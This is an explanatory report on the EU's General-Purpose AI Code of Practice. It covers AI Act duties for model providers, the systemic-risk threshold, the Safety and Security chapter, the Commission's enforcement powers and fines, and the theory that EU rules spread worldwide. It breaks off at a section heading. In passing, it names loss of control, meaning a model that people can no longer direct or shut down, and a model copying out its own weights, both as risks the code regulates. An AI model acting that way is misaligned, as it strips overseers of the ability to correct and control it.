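# The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and its influence on AI governance worldwide

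## The EU's rules for AI models and the voluntary arrangements around them

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with the European Union's rules for large AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the rules themselves are binding because they are part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). They apply to every company that puts such a model on the European market, even one with no office in Europe, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the subject.

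Outside the EU, most of the constraints on the same companies are voluntary. Developers write their own safety policies, sign pledges at summits and file reports with international bodies. A few American states and a few countries have passed laws. The EU is therefore unusual in having legal powers over these companies, most of which are based outside it.

### Why the Act covers models as well as products

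The Act began as a law about AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and its demands depended on what a system was for. It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications; the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives both examples. (The high-risk duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, after a July 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI.)

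ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and it did not fit their draft. The model inside it can sort job applications, tutor children or write code, and its developer cannot know in advance which of these a customer will want. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers responded by adding a parallel set of rules for models. National governments in particular were reluctant to put duties on the developers of the most advanced models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

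The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products (European Commission, *Article 3*). According to one of the Act's explanatory notes, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 97*). The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, and most of a provider's duties depend on that event.

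The Act regulates models as well as the products built on them, for two reasons. First, the firms that build the products often lack the necessary information. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a model that it rents from OpenAI. The firm has duties under the Act, but only OpenAI knows how it trained and tested the model. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page gives this as the reason for requiring model providers to keep technical documentation and pass information to the firms that build on their models. Second, a dangerous capability in one widely used model can appear in thousands of products at once, and a regulator that dealt with them one by one would always act too late. The Act calls this systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most capable models, with effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

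Two numbers do much of the sorting. Both count FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, while models above 10²⁵ FLOP face the additional duties for systemic risk, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The higher figure is a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model. It is a crude measure. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models above it at about 33 in mid-2025, whereas the code's authors had expected the strictest chapter to apply to between five and fifteen companies. (The gap is smaller than it looks, since one company may have several such models. Prović, it should be said, works for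 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies.)

The rules for models took effect in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

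For a year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The AI Office spent that year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, and these remain its "first tool of choice" now that it can also demand documents and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). The code makes these dialogues easier. The Commission and the member states' representatives have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers that don't sign may demonstrate compliance in another way.

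### The arrangements around the Act

The oldest and most detailed promises are the companies' own safety frameworks, written policies in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic had such policies before the EU code existed, and the code's safety chapter borrows the idea. A framework binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. If the company breaks its word, the usual consequence is criticism, unless a law separately requires it to keep the promise or the statement was misleading enough to interest a consumer-protection authority. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale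 risks such as bioterrorism.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were an attempt to turn these separate policies into a common pledge. Sixteen companies signed them in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, the Emirati group G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not mitigate. On paper, that is a stronger commitment than most laws contain. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page in February 2025, and CSIS counts 20 signers. No public body can penalise a signer that does nothing, and outsiders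 can only publish grades. CSIS reports poor grades from the Seoul Commitment Tracker, with a B– for Anthropic and C or worse for the other leading developers.

The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies relied on reporting instead. Under Japan's presidency in 2023 they agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and later asked the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to find a way of monitoring it. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 and publishes companies' completed responses. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. A simpler version followed on 28 May 2026, and the OECD (2026) announced more than 50 pledges to use it. Those pledging include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic,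 Google and Meta are not on that launch list. The scheme now extends well beyond the few firms that build the most powerful models, with correspondingly lighter demands on participants.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. The sanction is removal from a web page, which staff may impose if a company stops reporting or if its conduct turns out not to match its report. Since nobody at the OECD looks for such a mismatch, someone outside would have to find it.

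Governments have also built institutes to test models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 Britain became coordinator and the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", a change that the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents as a new focus on measurement. The network's first best-practice document, which accompanied a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

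None of this binds developers. The American institute, CAISI, tests unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but it does so under agreements with those companies, and Britain's institute has no enforcement power either. A company that stopped cooperating would lose some goodwill and a useful source of technical advice. The members also don't all want the same thing from the network. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said the institute would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

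Binding AI law outside the EU is recent and uneven. California's statute on the most advanced models has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's summary and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These laws cover developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The states can enforce them, and in California the attorney general can seek civil penalties. South Korea has a general AI law, which BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* calls the first binding one in the Asia-Pacific region, though most of that region still relies on voluntary approaches. The US federal government has pushed against binding rules. A presidential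 order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in June 2026 the White House chose a voluntary scheme for testing new models.

### A patchwork and its possible anchor

These rules and arrangements form a patchwork of overlapping laws, pledges, standards and institutes, with no single authority above them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described only the voluntary part as "a patchwork of guiding principles" without the enforceability of regulation. Political scientists prefer the term "regime complex", which Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced in 2004 for overlapping institutions that govern the same issue without a hierarchy among them. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) applied it to AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* because they saw that initiatives were multiplying across regions and levels of government, while no institution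 had taken on the role that the World Trade Organization plays in trade.

Opinions differ on whether this is a defect. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) found that fragmentation has real drawbacks but also lets rival forums experiment and adapt. The think tank Brookings goes further in *Network architecture for global AI policy* and considers attempts at consolidation premature. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) say the existing regime complex is weak, but they think strengthening it is the most realistic course because AI has become so central to competition between states.

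If nobody is going to build a central authority, instruments that other efforts build on could still provide some order. *Decoding AI Governance*, published jointly by Microsoft and the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls an instrument an "anchor" if it provides foundational context for other efforts, and a "hook" if it builds on an anchor. An anchor need not be binding, and the paper gives the Hiroshima reporting scheme as an example. The label is also easy to apply, and *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert meeting where participants warned of "anchor inflation". Several participants saw the OECD's non-binding AI principles as the nearest thing to a universal anchor.

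In the stricter sense that is more interesting for the EU, an anchor is a binding set of rules that voluntary arrangements can refer to and that outsiders can check them against. A safety framework published only on a company's website is just a promise. Once the company submits it to the AI Office as evidence of complying with the Act, officials can ask whether the company follows it and require an answer.

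The Act has the institutional structure for such a role. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen international AI arrangements from 0 to 5 on how much structure each has, such as a charter, a secretariat and a budget. The Act got 5, the Hiroshima process 3 and the Seoul summit 2. But a high score does not mean that an arrangement has wide influence. The same study places the Act at the far end of a cluster of mostly Western bodies concerned with rights and safety. Its main subject is an organisation that China proposed in July 2025 for states that may want neither a values test nor European-style rules. Even if the Act succeeded as a common reference point, it might connect only some of the world's AI arrangements.

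The EU's influence raises two separate questions. The first is whether its rules spread, either because companies apply them to users everywhere or because other legislatures copy them. The second is whether a jurisdiction with legal powers can get companies to keep promises they made elsewhere, even if nobody copies its law. The answers could differ. For example, California might write a statute without drawing on EU law, while a developer in San Francisco keeps its Seoul pledge more carefully because the EU's AI Office has started to ask about it.

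## What the code requires and what the Commission can enforce

The code is not legally binding, so a company that signs it and then ignores part of it does not break the law merely by doing so. The Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the AI Act or obstructing an inquiry under it. The code matters because the Act describes developers' duties only briefly. Article 55, for example, requires the developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but it lists no tests and sets no limit on acceptable risk. The code supplies a procedure for meeting such duties.

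### The duties in the Act

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including details of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an EU representative before the model goes on the market, according to the Commission's answers to companies' questions.

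Open-source developers are partly exempt. They need not prepare either set of documents or appoint a representative if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, they make no money from the licence, and they publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

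A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the July 2026 amendments left this threshold unchanged, but the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes it as "currently under review". In July 2025, the drafters of the code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wanted the Commission to update the figure or look at measures other than computing power.

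Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies have to reserve computing power for large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the run begins, and the notice can arrive before the model exists. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can place the model in the class on its own initiative.

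A company may argue that its model, despite its size, is not among the most capable. It generally can't succeed by pointing to the model's safeguards, because its classification depends on the risks the model would present without them. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission treats every version that a company develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and usually most expensive stage of training) as a single model, whatever name the company sells it under. A product released in late 2026 may therefore legally count as a model from before August 2025, which would give the company until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often can't tell whether a product qualifies, because the answer may depend on unpublished details of the training. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises companies to document which of their models the rules already cover.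 The rules can also apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to a service for EU customers or affects the rights of people in the EU.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page reproduces. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave harmfully. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

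### The legal standing of a code

Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that spell out these duties. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, assess whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55. They accepted this one. The Commission may also pass a separate legal act to give a code "general validity" across the EU (Article 56, reproduced on the legal website SpringLex, 2024).

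Harmonised standards would carry more legal weight than the code. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A code creates no such presumption, and companies may rely on a code only until a standard appears. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) expected the standards bodies to need up to three years.

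Article 56 of the Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, called for a code by 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had to weigh a code they had helped to shape against rules the Commission could impose on everyone.

### Transparency and copyright

The first two chapters apply to all providers. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, lists three measures in the Transparency chapter: signatories draw up documentation and keep it current, provide the relevant parts to those who need them, and maintain its quality and security. On the chapter's standard form, a signatory that doesn't know how much energy its training used must estimate the figure. If it lacks the computing or hardware data needed for an estimate, it must record what is missing, and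 the AI Office will work out its own figure.

The Copyright chapter turns the duty to have a copyright policy into rules of conduct. Signatories' web crawlers, which collect pages for training, may not bypass paywalls and must obey machine-readable notices from site owners who refuse collection. Signatories also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works and name a contact for complaints. The law firm Freshfields notes that the final version replaced "best efforts" wording with firmer commitments. Torchio and Goodger find the chapter too narrow because its rules on collection cover only crawling, while companies also get data from other sources, such as the users of their own platforms.

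### The Safety and Security chapter

The third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains ten commitments that apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

| Commitment | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and security framework | Write, follow and update a policy for managing systemic risks |
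| 2. Risk identification | Work out which systemic risks the model poses and write scenarios for them |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model and estimate each risk, before and after release |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Build safeguards that hold up against misuse and pressure |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
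| 7. Model reports | Give the AI Office a written account of each model's risks and safeguards |
| 8. Responsibility | Decide who manages and checks risk, and give them resources |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track, document and report them |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Keep records and publish summaries |

The framework is the code's version of the companies' own safety policies. In it, the company must define its own risk tiers and the safeguards for each, forecast when it expects to build a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, and state whether governments or other outsiders have any influence over the decision to go ahead. The company has to finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

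A company can still change its framework, but each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog with reasons. At least once a year after release, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on the framework, the company must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. It must record every instance in which it did not. The Seoul pledge placed no comparable duty on signatories to record breaches of their own policies. The framework must also stay "state-of-the-art", so the standard rises as the field improves.

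Four risks are compulsory for every signatory. The chapter's first appendix specifies them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

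Beyond these, each signatory must compile its own list of possible systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decide which of them its model poses. Torchio and Goodger mention major accidents, child sexual abuse material and effects on mental health as candidates. The signatory must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and from initiatives the Office has endorsed for this purpose. The chapter gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example, so here the code gives a voluntary arrangement a role in a signatory's legal compliance.

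How to treat these other risks caused much of the trouble during drafting. The second draft separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration", and critics objected that this made it optional to assess serious harms such as large-scale discrimination. The final text dropped the two labels, which Torchio and Goodger welcome, but it still treats the risks somewhat differently. A company must assess the risk of bioweapons regardless of its own view, but it must fully assess discrimination only if it concludes that its model poses that risk on a systemic scale.

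For each risk it has identified, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keeps monitoring after release. For cyberattacks, the company might write a scenario in which a criminal gang uses the model against a hospital's network, test how well the model performs the necessary steps, and compare the result with its risk tiers. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company must complete the whole process at least once before release.

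Neither the Act nor the code fixes how much risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own limit and has to justify it, so the AI Office must argue about the quality of the company's reasoning rather than cite a fixed number. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices", and expects it to improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

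Outside evaluators must also test the model. A company may skip this step if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none. Torchio and Goodger suspect that companies will use the first exception less than its apparent breadth suggests, because they want to present every release as new. After release, independent evaluators get free access to the model's most capable versions.

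All of this goes into the model report, which describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company must complete the assessment before release, but the AI Office need not see the full report until the day of release. A company acting in good faith may submit an interim version that day and the rest up to 15 business days later. Torchio and Goodger call the timing dangerous because regulators may learn about a new capability too late. The AI Office knows from the notification that a model is coming, and it should have the company's framework about a week before release. But it may not have the results for that particular model, which it would need in order to object.

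The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the eighth commitment requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report, published in late October 2026, presents this allocation as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and offers companies a checklist. Torchio and Goodger regret that the drafters removed whistleblower protections from the final version of the code, although the EU's general whistleblower directive still applies.

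Incident reporting has the firmest deadlines in the code. They run from when the company knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment or a violation of fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The Commission counts it as a breach if someone steals the model's parameters or if the model itself copies them out. The company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The report covers the chain of events, the harm,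 the root cause and the company's corrective actions. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Who sees the documents

Little of this is public. Every provider must publish its training summary, and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Signatories to the safety chapter also publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

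Companies send the full framework, the full model report and incident reports to the AI Office, and sometimes send incident reports to national authorities too. The technical documentation stays with the company until an authority requests it. Officials must keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets. An outsider checking whether a company kept a promise can therefore compare the promise with a published summary, but depends on the AI Office for anything the company left out.

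### What a signature changes

The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code, so a company that signs knows roughly what officials will look for. The Commission also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the European Commission could find that a company followed the code and still fell short of the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time and is not bound by an update to the code until it signs again. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years. A company can also sign a single chapter, as xAI did with Safety and Security, but must then prove compliance with its remaining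 duties by other means.

Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties as signatories. They must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and explain to the Commission why those means are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

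Signatories can also discuss what the code means with officials, through the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office, which chairs it, announced the taskforce on 2 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The taskforce aims to get companies to apply the code consistently, which matters because the code uses so many open-ended words like "appropriate". CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered the safety and copyright chapters.

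### From a request for information to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had formal enforcement powers over providers. The mildest is the request for information. The Commission can demand the documentation a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

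If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code.

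Article 93 then allows the Commission to request changes, and in serious cases to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The clause on requesting compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the duties for systemic risk. The Commission can request better safeguards against such a risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, so a worrying model report would not be enough on its own.

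Under the same article, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue before requesting measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A safeguard that a developer had promised only in its own policy could therefore become an enforceable obligation. Christoph compares this process to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their conduct.

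Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that acts intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Article 101* page applies this maximum to breaches of the Act, false or missing information, refusal of access to a model and failure to carry out a requested measure, so withholding information doesn't lower the possible fine. Christoph reports a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access, but the page contains no such tier. Those figures match Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

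The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response before it imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's powers escalate, but it does not have to use each one in turn, since a false answer to its first request for information is already grounds for a fine.

### An example: Google with and without a signature

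Google has signed the code. Suppose it estimates on 1 March that training a planned model will take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. Its framework must be final by 12 April or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier, and the AI Office should have a copy about a week later. Google then assesses the four compulsory risks and any others it has identified, brings in outside evaluators unless an exception applies, and submits its model report when it releases the model.

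Suppose researchers find the model far more useful for attacking power grids than the report suggested. The AI Office would probably begin with an informal technical dialogue to check whether Google had followed its own framework and the code. If Google's answers were unsatisfactory, the office could demand the test records and then evaluate the model. If the evaluation confirmed the concern, it could request stronger safeguards or the model's withdrawal. Google could offer binding commitments during this process. If Google had negligently failed to assess the risk, the Commission could also fine it for breaching Article 55 without ordering any measures first.

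If Google had never signed the code, the notification would still be due on 15 March, Article 55 would still require testing, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity, and the Commission would have the same formal powers. But the code's deadlines for the framework and the model report would not apply. Google would instead have to convince the Commission that its own method was adequate, probably while answering more requests for information. When the researchers published their findings, officials would have no agreed procedure to check Google against, so the dispute would start with whether Google's method was adequate.

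Signing the code would not change the maximum fine Google could face, but it could affect the size of a fine within that limit. Christoph puts the maximum, 3% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, which assumes that the Commission would count the whole group. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, along with the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, but does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office has announced a more lenient approach to signatories. A company that knowingly broke a detailed commitment might not benefit much from that leniency.

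For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less than that. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore in principle be fined 15% of it, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

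## The case that the EU's rules will spread worldwide through the market

The AI Act has no force in Brazil or Canada, but EU officials hoped it would change how companies build the models people there use, because a company that has adapted a model for Europe may find it cheapest to sell the same model everywhere. When the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* traces this expectation to Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University.

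### Bradford's theory

In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) described the EU's ability to set rules for global markets without treaties or the cooperation of other countries. The idea extends the older "California effect". Manufacturers that sell in California must meet its strict consumer and environmental standards, and many find it cheaper to build everything to those standards than to run two production lines.

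In Bradford's account, a foreign company first decides whether the European market is worth the cost of meeting EU rules. If it stays, it must decide whether to keep a second, less regulated product for its other customers. If the second product would cost more than it saves, the company follows the EU rule everywhere. Nobody outside Europe requires this, and the company might well prefer a laxer rule. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, calls the pressure an "involuntary incentive".

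In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules even to customers whose own governments don't require it. In the de jure effect, other legislatures write EU-style rules into their own law. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people also use "Brussels effect" for the direct reach of EU law over foreign companies. The AI Act has such reach, much as EU data protection law does, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). A Californian company that follows the Act when it serves customers in France is therefore obeying the law, and the de facto effect begins when it also follows the Act for customers in Texas.

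Bradford sets five conditions for rules to spread through the market, all of which must hold. First, the market must be large enough that companies won't give it up. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so EU rules on scrapped vehicles had little effect on them, while Japanese and Korean manufacturers adapted. Second, the regulator must be able to write workable rules and punish companies that break them. Third, it must want strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell under the laxer ones too. Until the 1980s the United States often set the strictest standard for consumer and environmental protection.

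The fourth condition, which Bradford calls inelasticity, is that the target of the rules can't easily move away. European consumers mostly stay where they are, so companies that want to sell to them have to follow European rules. A bank, by contrast, can avoid a tax by shifting a trade out of Europe.

These conditions explain why foreign companies obey EU rules in Europe, but only the last, non-divisibility, explains why they would follow them elsewhere. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, considers it the most important condition for the analysis. A product is non-divisible if splitting it by region is impossible or costs too much. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion takeover of Honeywell in 2001, the companies could not merge anywhere, although the American authorities had cleared the deal. The obstacle can also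 be technical, as when Google struggled to separate the data it collected in Europe from the rest. It was economic for the chemicals company Dow, which announced that its entire production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation. A company may also worry about its reputation if it visibly protects Europeans better than its other customers.

The theory predicts that EU rules won't spread through the market when companies can cheaply treat each region differently. Film distributors, for example, sold DVDs with different region codes, and an employer can follow European rules on working hours in Germany without extending them to its staff in Vietnam.

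### Data protection as the precedent

The standard example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual turnover. It requires "privacy by design", so companies must build privacy protection into a product from the start. Bradford argues that this pushes them towards a single design, with default settings that satisfy the strictest regulator.

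*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), the most detailed attempt to apply the theory to AI, also starts from this precedent. It cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on GDPR compliance, and another 9% expected to spend more. The survey shows how many foreign companies the law reached, but not how many of them gave Americans the same protection as Europeans.

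The GDPR also spread through legislation. California adopted similar privacy laws, and China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives citizens comparable rights against private companies, though not against the state. Some large technology companies argued for a US federal equivalent, as Bradford's theory predicts. But Greenleaf points out that governments copying the GDPR is a different process from companies extending it through the market, so the law's many imitators are weak evidence for the market mechanism.

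Enforcement of the GDPR was uneven. Siegmann and Anderljung count about 91 fines in the first year and 990 by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. They also cite the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' finding that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved.

### The conditions applied to general-purpose models

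Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about the Commission's 2021 draft, which contained no duties for general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the law, and thought this might include its treatment of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Lawmakers have since imposed duties directly on the providers of these models, which strengthens the argument.

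The two researchers had no precise figures for the EU's share of the world AI market, so they compared three estimates. Europe accounted for about 20% of world spending on AI in 2021. The Commission put the EU's share of the AI market at 22%, assuming that it matched the EU's share of the software market. The EU also produced about 15% of world GDP. The researchers settled on an estimate of at least 15%. These numbers are old and cover the whole AI industry, but a developer would need a strong reason to abandon a market of that size.

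They add a condition missing from Bradford's list, that the industry should consist of a few large multinational companies. Such companies can spread the cost of compliance over more sales, and they can more easily settle on the same strategy, so that none loses customers by being stricter than the others. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech worldwide. Because that code was voluntary, like the code of practice, it is a closer precedent than the GDPR.

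The argument that the EU has enough regulatory capacity rests mainly on the AI Office. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, doubts that the Act will match the GDPR's influence but counts the office's hiring of legal and technical experts in its favour. The AI Office is also the single supervisor for developers of general-purpose models, so cases can't pile up, as they can under the GDPR, with the national authority of whichever country hosts a company's headquarters.

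To spread through the market, the EU's rules need only demand something that other laws don't, even if they aren't stricter in every respect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States and to act first, which would give other countries a reason to keep their own laws compatible. The Act does set a lower computing threshold than the American state laws.

European demand for AI models is also fairly inelastic. A manufacturer might move some operations abroad to escape the Act, but moving is expensive, and ordinary users won't leave the EU just to use a different chatbot. The main alternative to regulated AI in Europe is working without AI, which becomes less practical as businesses depend on it more.

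Customers outside Europe can switch to a competitor that ignores EU rules if the compliant model is slower or more restrictive. The theory therefore holds only if compliance does little damage to the product, or improves it in ways buyers notice.

### One training run for the whole world

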